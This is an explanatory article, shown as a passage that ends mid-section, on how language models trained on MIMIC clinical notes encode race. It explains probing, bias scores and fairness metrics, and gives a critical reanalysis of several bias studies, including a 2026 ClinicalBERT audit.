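# How language models trained on clinical notes encode race, and how unstable that encoding is

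## Clinical notes, language models and what it means to encode race

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors, nurses and other clinicians write about their patients. Language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text, can use these notes to estimate how likely a patient is to die in hospital or to have a particular disease. These models also pick up the patient's race, even after researchers delete the racial words from the notes. Researchers have studied what else the models associate with race and whether those associations change predictions. Their findings often depend on which hospital, model or even training run they examined.

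### The notes and where researchers get them

Intensive care nurses type a progress note at the end of each shift. According to *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, these notes cover the patient's history, physical and psychological state, medication and test results, and are full of misspellings and non-standard abbreviations. A discharge summary is longer and more orderly, and explains why the patient came in, what happened during the stay and what should happen afterwards. Radiology reports mostly follow a template. Any of these documents can contain a proxy, a word or fact that correlates with race without naming it, such as the language a patient speaks, an illness or a description of skin.

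Privacy rules make clinical notes hard to share, so most of the research uses MIMIC, a set of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Researchers get access after completing a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults whom the hospital treated in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-III has about 2 million notes and records each patient's ethnicity, language and insurance, according to *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in models trained on those notes.

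MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, comes from the same hospital. It covers 2008 to 2019, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, and *Significant adverse prognostic events in patients with urosepsis* uses a later version that runs to 2022. Its notes, described by Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, consist of 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports. They include no nursing notes, so work on this hospital's nursing notes has to use MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also overlap in time. A result that holds in both is reassuring, but the evidence still comes from one hospital.

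De-identification removes details such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, and MIMIC-IV replaces each with three underscores. US privacy law does not list race among the identifiers that must be removed, so it stays in the patient's demographic record and in any note where a clinician wrote it down.

Newer models still depend on one hospital. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 clinical datasets from several countries to avoid relying on a single source, but MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV supply about 98 percent of the clinical text by their token counts.

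### From a note to a prediction

Much of the early work used BERT, a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and picked 15 percent of them at random for the model to predict. The training program replaces 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a blank and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. It does not blank them all because blanks will not appear when people later use the model. For each chosen position, BERT assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the original token more probable.

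Nobody has to label the notes to train a model to predict missing words. Given "started on ___ for pneumonia", a model predicts the missing word better if it has learned which drugs treat pneumonia. Its predictions also improve if it has learned any other pattern in how clinicians write, including differences in what they write about patients of different races.

Before guessing, the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained BERT further on the MIMIC-III notes and looked at how words' nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar embeddings, changed. In a model trained on biomedical research articles, the nearest neighbours of "discharge" included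 "wave" and "sight". After training on hospital notes, they were all words that fit a hospital setting.

To turn this into a predictor, developers take one representation that summarises the whole text and add a small layer that uses weighted sums of its numbers to score each possible outcome. They then train the added layer and the model together on notes with known outcomes, a step called fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 21,139 MIMIC-III admissions. ModernBERT, a recent masked model, reached an AUC of 0.87 from notes alone and 0.93 when vital signs and laboratory results were added. Generative models, which produce text one token at a time, scored between 0.85 and 0.88 from notes alone.

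AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose two patients who died had risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who survived had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The 0.8 is higher than all three survivors' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same arithmetic works for a classifier used to distinguish patients recorded as Black from patients recorded as white.

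The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUC at 0.83, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would no longer flag anyone. Two groups of patients can therefore have the same AUC but quite different errors once a hospital picks a cut-off.

### Encoding, association and dependence

"The model knows the patient's race" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of test.

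A model encodes race if race can be recovered from its representations. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts recorded race from the representations. They freeze the language model, run notes through it and collect the representations, then train the probe on some patients and test it on others. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain that leaving race out of the input doesn't prevent this, because other features often contain "redundant encodings" from which a program can work out the removed attribute.

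Association means that the model links race to other concepts. The usual test is a fill-in-the-blank score. Researchers write a sentence that mentions a patient's race, leave a blank for a diagnosis or a description of behaviour, and compare the probabilities the model gives to particular words when the race changes. This measures the model's behaviour on that sentence, and a classifier fine-tuned to predict death from a full note may behave differently.

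A model's prediction depends on race if changing race, or the model's internal trace of it, would change the prediction. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same case twice with only the stated race changed. They can also alter the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) that seem to carry race and check whether the output changes. The first test can miss the influence of proxies for race when the word "Black" itself has no effect. The second can disturb other information stored in the same activations.

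The most common mistake is to conclude that a model's predictions depend on race because the model encodes race. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this mistake to the design of the method. The probe learns a different task from the original model, and its score is computed without the original model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns against the same mistake.

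Belinkov reviews several experiments, mostly on grammatical properties, that show how the inference fails. Probes can extract a good deal even from a network with random weights, so a probe's score needs a baseline. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise, and found that more complex probes often did well even then, so a high score may be partly due to the probe rather than the model's representations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could recover a property even from models trained on data where it was useless for the task. Most directly, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing a property with a high probe score from a model's representations did not necessarily reduce performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement by using a probe to adjust its representations.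 A model therefore uses some of the properties that probes find but not others, and only an intervention can show which.

If a nurse writes that a patient needs a Spanish interpreter, the model's representation of the note will probably retain that, and a probe can use it to guess the patient's recorded race. The model's estimate of the patient's risk of death may still not depend on it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may have been too crude to find it.

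### Gaps between groups

A separate question is whether predictions are worse, or wrong in a different way, for one group. Three definitions of such a disparity are common in the literature, and an example with invented counts shows how they can give different results. Suppose a classifier flags patients as ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Actually ill | 20 | 40 |
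| Ill and flagged | 16 | 32 |
| Healthy and flagged | 8 | 12 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 44% |
| Share of ill patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 10% | 20% |

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. It fails here because the classifier flags 24 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal flag rates only among people who have the outcome of interest. It holds because the classifier flags 80 percent of ill patients in both groups. Their stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal flag rates among healthy patients. It fails because healthy patients in group B get false alarms twice as often as those in group A.

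A perfect classifier would flag 20 patients in group A and 40 in group B, so it would violate demographic parity. Forcing it to flag 30 in each would mean at least 10 false alarms in group A and at least 10 missed illnesses in group B. Parity can therefore be the wrong aim when illness rates differ. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, a study of mental illness around childbirth, instead uses the parity figure to check whether its models reproduce known differences in how common the illness is.

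The argument assumes that the illness counts are correct. If doctors miss the disease more often in group A, the group might really have 30 cases, ten of them recorded as healthy. The classifier would then appear to satisfy equal opportunity when measured against the recorded diagnoses, while still missing the patients whom doctors had missed.

A developer also cannot satisfy every reasonable fairness condition at once. If the classifier made only 6 false alarms in group B, equalized odds would hold exactly. But flags would be correct for 84 percent of flagged patients in group B and 67 percent in group A, so a flag would be stronger evidence of illness in group B. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* notes that such conflicts are provable and, in practice, unavoidable when illness rates differ between groups.

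Which error matters more depends on the task. When a chest X-ray model predicts "no finding", a false positive means a sick person is sent home. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* therefore compares false positive rates for that label and false negative rates for diseases. It also compares calibration, which is how well predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs in each group.

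Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of bias. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies, of which five used differences in equal opportunity, four used accuracy and two used a ratio version of demographic parity. Nine of the 12 used only one metric. Most of the 24 studies reviewed in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) gave no reason for their choice of method.

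The choice of fairness measure can determine whether a change appears to make a model fairer. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined UTICalc, which is a simple calculator, not a language model, that estimates the risk of urinary infection in feverish young children. Its first version used race as a predictor. A later version dropped race and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. Equal opportunity improved significantly, but the gap in expected outcomes between Black and other children did not change significantly. The researchers estimated that gap from the costs of tests, treatment and missed infections.

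### Race as an entry in the record

Race in this research means the category in a patient's record, ideally one the patient chose. It is a social category whose boundaries vary between and within societies. Anderson and colleagues warn that a model builder who uses race as a proxy for genetic or biological differences risks building stereotypes into the model instead. Race is still worth studying because people's treatment can depend on how others classify them.

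The race entry is often missing or wrong. Patients decline to answer, staff leave the field blank or fill it in based on the patient's appearance, and the few categories available describe many people poorly. Some researchers estimate missing entries from surnames and addresses, or train models to infer them from the notes. Most of the studies that Anadria and colleagues reviewed did not report how the race labels had been determined.

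A probe's AUC measures only how well its predictions agree with the recorded race. Random mistakes in the labels will usually lower it. But if a clerk guessed a patient's race from the language she spoke, and the nurse mentioned that language in the note, the probe may match the clerk's guess better than it would match the patient's own answer.

### Kinds of instability

A finding about race is unstable if it changes with something that should not matter or that the researcher did not mean to study. The most obvious examples are the hospital and the period the notes come from. Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledge that care practices differ considerably between institutions and that their notes come from one hospital's intensive care unit. Change over time is hard to study in MIMIC-III because its makers shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the 22nd century. MIMIC-IV adds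 an approximate true period, such as 2011 to 2013, so researchers can compare notes from different years.

Results also differ somewhat between training runs, even with the same data and settings, because fine-tuning starts with random weights in the added layer and presents the examples in random order. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT sometimes unstable on small datasets, and kept the best of several runs. Sounack and colleagues trained with five random seeds (numbers that fix these random choices) and reported the median. Either practice is reasonable for ranking models, but it hides the spread between runs, which readers need to judge a gap between groups. In the invented table, a run that caught two fewer of the 20 ill patients in group A would create a gap of ten percentage points.

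Two models usually differ in both training text and design, and Belinkov points out that either may explain a difference between their probe scores.

Finally, the wording of the input can change. Swapping only the stated race in a case measures how far that patient's prediction moves, and any consistent movement is evidence that the prediction depends on race. Rephrasing the case and repeating the swap tests whether the result holds under different wording. If a model rates the Black patient as higher risk in one phrasing and the white patient as higher risk in another, its predictions depend on race in both, but the direction of the effect is unstable.

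## Fill-in-the-blank tests of models trained on hospital notes

*Hurtful Words* describes itself as the first study to show that a BERT model trained on clinical notes performs differently for patients of different genders, ethnicities, languages and types of insurance. The researchers further trained SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, on the MIMIC-III notes. They dropped outpatient notes, which they could not link to details such as insurance, and replaced each de-identification marker with a token for its type, such as a date. They hid whole words rather than word pieces, because a model can often guess a missing piece from the rest of the word. They trained the model on about 8 million short passages, then on about 4 million longer ones of up to 512 tokens.

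The team could therefore compare SciBERT with the same model after further training on MIMIC's hospital notes. A difference between the two is evidence of what the notes added.

### A single completion and a more careful score

In the study's opening example, a sentence adapted from real notes describes a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and ends with "sent to" and a blank. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as "caucasian" or "white", and "prison" when the patient was described as "african", "african american" or "black".

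These completions came from SciBERT, not the MIMIC-trained model, so they aren't evidence of what a model learns from hospital notes. They also show only the model's top guess for one sentence. If "hospital" and "prison" had almost equal probabilities, a tiny change could reverse their order.

For a finer measure the team used the log probability bias score, which Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, had proposed for BERT. The score allows for the fact that some words are common everywhere. If a model prefers "man" to "woman" in every sentence, a preference for "man" in a sentence about diabetes is no sign of a link between men and diabetes. The score therefore compares the word's probability when the diagnosis is visible with its probability when the diagnosis is hidden too, which is called the prior:

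score(word) = log [ P(word, diagnosis visible) / P(word, diagnosis hidden) ]

bias score = score("man") − score("woman")

One of the sentences in *Hurtful Words* is "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history. Suppose a model gives these probabilities, which are invented:

| | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes hidden | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Diabetes visible | 0.44 | 0.16 |
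| Ratio | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Score (natural log of the ratio) | 0.10 | −0.22 |

The bias score is 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32. "Man" was twice as probable as "woman" before the diagnosis appeared and 2.75 times as probable afterwards. The odds rose by a factor of 1.375, whose natural logarithm is 0.32. A score of zero would mean that the diagnosis did not change the model's relative preference, however strong that preference was to begin with.

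Kurita and colleagues applied the score to race and found a significant difference between "black" and "white" people in how strongly general-purpose BERT linked them to pleasant and unpleasant words. *Hurtful Words* used the score only for gender. It tested eight topics, including addiction, HIV and "do not resuscitate" orders, with 256 to 18,000 sentence variants for each. SciBERT's scores for men and women differed significantly in two topics. The MIMIC-trained model's scores differed significantly in seven, and were higher for male words in all seven.

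The team proposes that training on the notes moved the model towards the gender majority in them. This explanation fits six of the eight topics. The exceptions are painkillers, where most patients were men but the scores did not differ significantly, and mental illness, where 51.6 percent of patients were women but the model leaned towards men.

Diabetes also fits the explanation poorly. Men made up 56.3 percent of patients whose discharge notes mentioned it and about 56 percent of all patients in the study's diagnosis tasks, so diabetes was almost no help in predicting a patient's gender in this hospital. The MIMIC-trained model nevertheless scored 0.205 for male words and −0.865 for female ones. If the logarithms are natural, a mention of diabetes roughly tripled the odds of a male word. The model may have exaggerated a weak pattern, or its guesses may be odd when a sentence has two blanks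 and little other context. The score can't distinguish between these explanations.

A high score also doesn't guarantee an effect on a practical task. Kurita and colleagues tested this with a program that used BERT to work out which person a pronoun referred to. When a sentence's topics leaned more towards men, the program was more likely to leave a female pronoun unmatched. The correlation was statistically clear but weak (0.207).

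### Gaps on 57 prediction tasks

*Hurtful Words* tested practical effects separately. The team froze the MIMIC-trained model and trained a small neural network on its representations for each of 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were 28 diagnosis tasks, each run once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. Each network also received the patient's age and three scores for severity of illness at admission.

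The team gave most weight to recall, the share of ill patients a classifier flags, because they considered a missed illness worse than a false alarm. A gap in recall between groups violates equal opportunity. They counted a gap as significant if its 95 percent interval, estimated by resampling the test patients 1,000 times, excluded zero. The last column of the table is corrected for the large number of comparisons.

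| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Of these, lower recall for this group | Tasks left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| English speakers | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| White | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asian | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medicare | 33 | 5 | 35 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 14 | 12 |

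With 57 tests at the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps. The method for race and insurance makes chance findings more likely, because it compares each group with whichever other group differs from it most. The five gaps for Black patients, which fall to two after correction, are weak evidence. The seven for Hispanic patients are stronger, since all point the same way and remain significant after correction. The ten for "Other" are harder to interpret because the team describes that category as poorly labelled and very mixed. Repeated training runs on the same data also show that such gaps are unreliable when groups are small.

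The count of significant results for Medicare rises from 33 to 35 after correction, even though a correction of this kind can only remove significant results. The two columns must come from somewhat different calculations, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

The largest gaps were between types of insurance, not races. In 28 of the 33 tasks with a significant recall gap, classifiers caught a larger share of ill patients on Medicare, the US public programme mainly for people over 65. They also flagged Medicare patients more often overall and gave them more false alarms. They flagged Hispanic patients less often, gave them fewer false alarms and missed more of their illnesses.

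A single cut-off can produce both patterns, because a group with higher average risk scores will have more members above the cut-off, both ill and healthy. Part of the Medicare gap may therefore reflect age, which the networks received as an input. The team did not try to separate such causes and wrote that doing so was "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

The diagnoses came from billing codes, which the team treated as correct, so the recall gaps do not count illnesses that doctors missed.

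### What adversarial debiasing left in place

The team then tried to remove group information from the model with adversarial debiasing. During training on the notes, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the patient's gender from BERT's representation. Training updates the adversary as usual but reverses its error signal before passing it back to BERT, so BERT's weights change to make gender harder to predict. Meanwhile, BERT keeps learning to fill in blanks.

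Performance at predicting diagnoses and deaths barely dropped, but the gaps between men and women mostly remained. The number of tasks with a significant gap fell from 13 to 9 for recall, but stayed at 25 for the share of patients flagged and at 20 for the false alarm rate.

The adversary failed to predict gender by the end of training, but the finished representations still contained information about it. A new classifier that the researchers trained on those representations predicted gender with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the original model. The researchers suspected that their three-layer adversary was too weak for a model as large as BERT. It may also have mattered that the adversary received only BERT's last layer, while the prediction networks used the last four.

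When the team repeated the debiasing with ethnicity instead of gender, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap for Black patients rose from five to seven before correction. Four of the original five gaps disadvantaged Black patients, but five of the later seven favoured them. The figures do not show whether debiasing caused this reversal or whether a second training run would have caused it anyway.

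Removing every trace of gender from the representations might have been undesirable anyway, because predictions made from them would then satisfy demographic parity even for illnesses that are more common in one group. Researchers have since tried other ways of removing race from representations.

### Different measures and different wordings

*Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models* (Kim, Kim and Johnson, 2023) applied the fill-in-the-blank test to race, which *Hurtful Words* had not done. It gave four models sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with ___", changed the patient's race, gender or age, and compared the lists of illnesses the models predicted. The models were BERT, BioBERT (trained on biomedical research), ClinicalBERT (BioBERT trained further on MIMIC-III) and a model for longer texts also trained on MIMIC-III.

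The researchers measured how much the models' lists of guesses overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. Across racial groups, the average overlap was 0.79 for BERT and 0.68 for ClinicalBERT, so race made more difference in ClinicalBERT. Gender made less difference in ClinicalBERT than in BERT, with overlaps of 0.86 and 0.71. But the researchers did not report how much the lists would change if the sentence was reworded and the race stayed the same, so it is unclear whether 0.68 is low. The top guess depended more on the model than on race. BioBERT's top guess was malaria for all five racial groups, and ClinicalBERT's was pneumonia for four of the five.

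Kim and colleagues also tested an association found in real hospitals, where Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive cardiac catheterization, a heart procedure. They used two scores, with opposite results. The first, the raw probability of the group word in a sentence about the procedure, was more than three times as high for white patients. The second, the probability of the rest of the sentence given the group, was higher for Black patients. Unlike Kurita and colleagues' score, which uses a prior, the first score does not correct for how common each group word is in general.

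That correction does not protect against changes in wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, applied the log probability bias score to RoBERTa, a general-purpose relative of BERT, and checked which personality traits it linked more strongly to men than to women. They then made small changes to the sentence:

| Sentence | Positive traits linked more to men | Negative traits linked more to men |
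|---|---|---|
| "[person] is [trait]" | 22% | 21% |
| "[person] was [trait]" | 67% | 71% |
| "[person] can be described as [trait]" | 6% | 3% |

A researcher who used only the past-tense sentence would conclude that RoBERTa links most traits to men, but either of the other sentences would lead to the opposite conclusion. The choice of model matters as much as the wording. Kurita and colleagues used the "is" sentence with BERT and found that about 80 percent of both positive and negative traits were more strongly associated with men. These experiments concern gender in general-purpose models, but the calculation is the same for racial terms in clinical models.

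### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tried to avoid artificial sentences by taking 98 from the MIMIC-III notes. Soetan tested the ClinicalBERT model that Alsentzer and colleagues released in 2019, which is old but still relevant. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) cites it as an example of a clinical model that beats older machine-learning methods at recognising stigmatising language.

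Soetan inserted one of eight descriptions into each sentence, combining male or female with white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The blank was a word about the patient's behaviour. For example, "The patient requested not to unwrap" became a sentence about a "white male patient" or a "black female patient", with "requested" hidden. This reverses the test in *Hurtful Words*, where the model guessed the patient's group from the medical context. For words such as "agitated" and "refused", the score was

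log P(word | Black female patient) − log P(word | white male patient)

and likewise for the other groups. White men were always the reference group. There is no need for a separate prior, because the same word appears on both sides and its general frequency cancels out. For words about agency, such as "requested" and "agreed", Soetan compared raw probabilities instead.

ClinicalBERT gave "requested", "agreed", "declined" and "agitated" lower probabilities for Black men and Black women than for white men. It gave "agitated" a higher probability for Hispanic and Asian men, and "refused" a lower probability for Black women, Hispanic men and white women.

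Soetan then asked whether the model had inherited these differences from the notes. If "requested" appeared less often in notes about Black patients, the model might simply reflect that. Soetan counted each word per 10,000 tokens in notes about patients of each recorded race, compared the direction of the difference with the model's, and called a mismatch a "contradiction". "Refused" was the most striking case, appearing at a rate of 15.38 in notes about Black patients and 7.75 in notes about white patients, although the model gave it a lower probability for Black patients.

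Soetan reports that 21 of 32 statistically significant findings (65.6 percent) contradicted the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 did. Soetan concludes that ClinicalBERT's bias comes mainly from "model-internal amplification" rather than from its training data.

### Problems with the count

The audit's results tables and method section both give 17 significant findings, but its headline figure uses 32. The comparison with the notes lists only 20 items, and several of these, such as "cooperative" and "compliance", are not among the significant results.

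The total of 32 appears to combine 24 comparisons, from eight words across three racial groups, with the eight significant results for agency words. Adding these separately for each group gives 15 for Black, 8 for Hispanic and 9 for Asian patients, which matches the audit's totals. If this reconstruction is right, many of the 32 were not significant findings.

Even at face value, 21 of 32 is not strong evidence. If the model's differences were unrelated to the notes, the two directions would disagree about half the time, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would have a probability of about 0.11. The result of 12 of 15 looks stronger, with a probability of about 0.035, but it comes from the most extreme of three racial groups. Its items are also not independent, because Black men and Black women have separate model results but share a single word count, so the audit counts the same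 fact about the notes twice.

The even odds are also wrong for Black patients. Of the 12 words in the audit's frequency table, 10 were more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. A drop in the probability of almost any of these words would therefore count as a contradiction. If adding "black" to a sentence slightly lowered the probability of most of them, for whatever reason, the audit would find a high contradiction rate even without any specific link between race and behaviour.

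A recount using only the results that the audit lists as significant is more favourable to Soetan. Of these 17 results, 16 concern race (the other compares white women with white men), and 13 of those 16 contradict the notes. The inflated total therefore doesn't fully explain the mismatch, but whether the mismatch is meaningful depends on the word counts.

### How few words the comparison rests on

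All 12 rates for Black patients are whole multiples of one use in 13,000 tokens, and all the rates for white patients fit a total of 89,000. In the same way, the rates for Hispanic and Asian patients fit totals of only 2,400 and 2,100. ClinicalBERT's training drew on about 2 million notes, so the audit seems to have compared the model with a very small sample. The implied numbers of uses, worked out from the published rates, are:

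| Word | White: rate per 10,000 (uses) | Black: rate per 10,000 (uses) | Model's probability for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 7.75 (69) | 15.38 (20) | lower, women only |
| requested | 4.49 (40) | 8.46 (11) | lower |
| declined | 5.96 (53) | 8.46 (11) | lower |
| agreed | 5.17 (46) | 5.38 (7) | lower |
| agitated | 4.38 (39) | 4.62 (6) | lower |
| presented | 41.91 (373) | 50.77 (66) | higher, women only |

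Seven of the 13 contradictions depend on a single occurrence of one word. If "agreed" had appeared one fewer time in the notes about Black patients, the difference in that word's rate would have reversed direction and two contradictions would have become matches. The same is true of "agitated". Neither "agitated" nor "requested" appeared in the notes about Asian patients, and a single use of either would have put its rate above the rate for white patients.

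The figures also vary within the audit. Its main table lists "compliance" at 5.17 for white patients and 7.69 for Black patients, but its appendix lists 8.21 and 6.43, which reverses the difference. Using the appendix figures would change one of the contradictions for Black patients to a match.

The difference for "refused" is larger and fits evidence from other collections of notes. *Negative Patient Descriptors*, a study of 18,459 patients, found that "refused" was the most common negative description. Black patients' odds of having at least one negative description in their records were 2.54 times those of white patients, after adjustment for other characteristics. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* found such language in 7 percent of notes about Black patients without sickle cell disease and 3 percent of notes in a comparison group. So it is plausible that clinicians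 at Beth Israel Deaconess also wrote "refused" more often about Black patients.

### Which results survive correction

The model's side of the comparison has problems too. Soetan states that all 17 significant results survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a method of limiting the share of false findings among many tests. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the description made no difference. The method then finds the largest p-value that is no greater than

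0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests

and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Two of the 17 results have p-values of 0.050. A result with that p-value would survive the correction only if no other test had a larger one, but the audit also reports tests with p-values of 0.052 and 0.340. The claim that all 17 survived therefore cannot be right, unless the correction left out the tests that failed, which would defeat its purpose.

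The audit's word lists have 17 entries, counting "refused" twice, and each entry has seven comparisons with white men, which would make 119 tests. After correction for 119 tests, only three results remain significant: "requested" for Black men, and "requested" and "agreed" for Black women. If Soetan tested only the 12 words in the frequency table, there were 84 tests, and "agreed" for Black men also remains significant.

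None of the results for "agitated", "confused" or "refused" survives in either case. The published statistics imply that the tests for "agitated" used only nine sentences and those for "confused" only five. Five sentences are too few to represent how a model treats a word, because a change of tense can alter such scores so much.

### Inherited or amplified bias

Even with perfect counts, the audit's comparison would be mismatched, because the word counts are grouped by the race in the patient's record, while the model's probabilities depend on a racial word in the sentence. ClinicalBERT learned only from the text of the notes, and a nurse who writes "pt refused meds" about a Black patient usually has no reason to mention race in that sentence. The sentence raises the count of "refused" for Black patients but doesn't train the model to associate "refused" with the word "black".

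The training method makes this problem worse. Alsentzer and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT on passages of at most 128 tokens. If "African American" appears at the top of a long note and "refused" much further down, the two never share a training passage. A fairer comparison would count "refused" only in passages that mention the patient's race. Soetan acknowledges that the audit used overall word frequencies, not frequencies in context, and that phrases such as "black male patient" may be rare in the notes.

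The model could also have learned associations before it was trained on the hospital notes. The version that Soetan tested began as BioBERT, which had already been trained on biomedical research articles. An association that does not match the notes might still be inherited from the text used in that earlier training.

The word "amplification" is also a difficulty. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses it in the standard sense, meaning that a model's predictions are biased in the same direction as its data, but more strongly. Suppose a label applies to 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. A model that predicts it for 30 and 10 percent amplifies the difference, and one that predicts it for 12 and 10 percent dampens it. A model that predicts it for 8 and 10 percent reverses the difference, but the paper's measure also counts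 this as dampening.

Soetan's contradictions are all reversals, so none of them counts as amplification under this definition. Amplification could occur only in the cases the audit classed as reflecting the notes, and the audit did not check whether the model's differences in those cases were larger than those in the notes.

Models can amplify bias. Hall and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by inverting the colours of some pictures to create two artificial groups and controlling how closely group and label were related. The trained models often exaggerated that relationship. The amount of exaggeration varied with model size, the amount of training data and the stage of training, so a result for one model may not hold for another. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) likewise found that the effect of patients' demographic details on predicted opioid prescriptions differed between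 model designs and training texts, often unpredictably.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Soetan's. In a small set of sentences from one hospital, ClinicalBERT gives "requested" and "agreed" a lower probability when the patient is a Black man or woman than when the patient is a white man. This association with race in the model is worth testing with more sentences and other wordings. Its source is unknown. Following the comparison of models in *Hurtful Words*, one could run the same sentences through BioBERT and ClinicalBERT to see whether the difference appears only after training on the notes.

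Soetan concludes that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough to correct the bias. That would follow if the notes did not cause the bias, but the audit has not ruled them out as a cause.

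## Predicting race from nursing notes with racial words removed

Researchers can also remove the racial words from real notes and test whether a program can still predict the patient's race, whereas fill-in-the-blank tests add racial words to a sentence.

An early study suggested that models could barely predict race from clinical notes, even with the racial words left in. In *What's in a Note?*, Boag, Doss and colleagues (2018) used MIMIC-III notes on 29,979 patients to predict facts that the hospital had recorded elsewhere. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 for gender and 0.82 for death in hospital, but only 0.62 for ethnicity, defined as white or non-white. They thought ethnicity was hard to predict because clinicians rarely wrote down a patient's race, and usually mentioned ethnicity only to record a language barrier.

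In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead blamed the grouping of all non-white patients together, which can make useful words uninformative. Suppose, with invented figures, that "asthma" appears in the notes of 20 percent of Black patients, 10 percent of white patients and 5 percent of Asian patients. The word helps to separate Black patients from white patients. But if the non-white group has two Asian patients for every Black patient, "asthma" appears in 10 percent of that group's notes too, so it can't help to separate the group from white patients. Judging by the ratio of Black to white adults in Adam and colleagues' data from the same hospital, Black patients made up only about a quarter of Boag's non-white group.

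Besides the grouping, Boag and colleagues were handicapped by how little text they used. They took at most 24 notes per patient and kept only 20 words from each, chosen by a score that favours words that are rare in other patients' notes. They acknowledged that this score undervalues common words, including ones that carry demographic information. Adam and colleagues kept the whole text, so their better results can't be attributed entirely to the change of groups.

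### Finding and removing the racial words

Adam and colleagues compared only patients who had reported their race as Black or white. They used 668,768 nursing notes on 28,032 patients from a Boston hospital, in the MIMIC-III database, and about 3.6 million nursing notes on 29,807 patients from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. Black patients made up 10 percent of the Boston group and 20 percent of the New York group. Both groups included adults and newborns in intensive care, and the researchers used only each patient's first stay.

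Leaving the racial words in would have made the task partly trivial. Cobert (2024) found that clinicians mentioned race in the intensive care notes of 20.8 percent of Black patients and 9.1 percent of white patients, so even the presence of a racial word is a clue to the patient's race.

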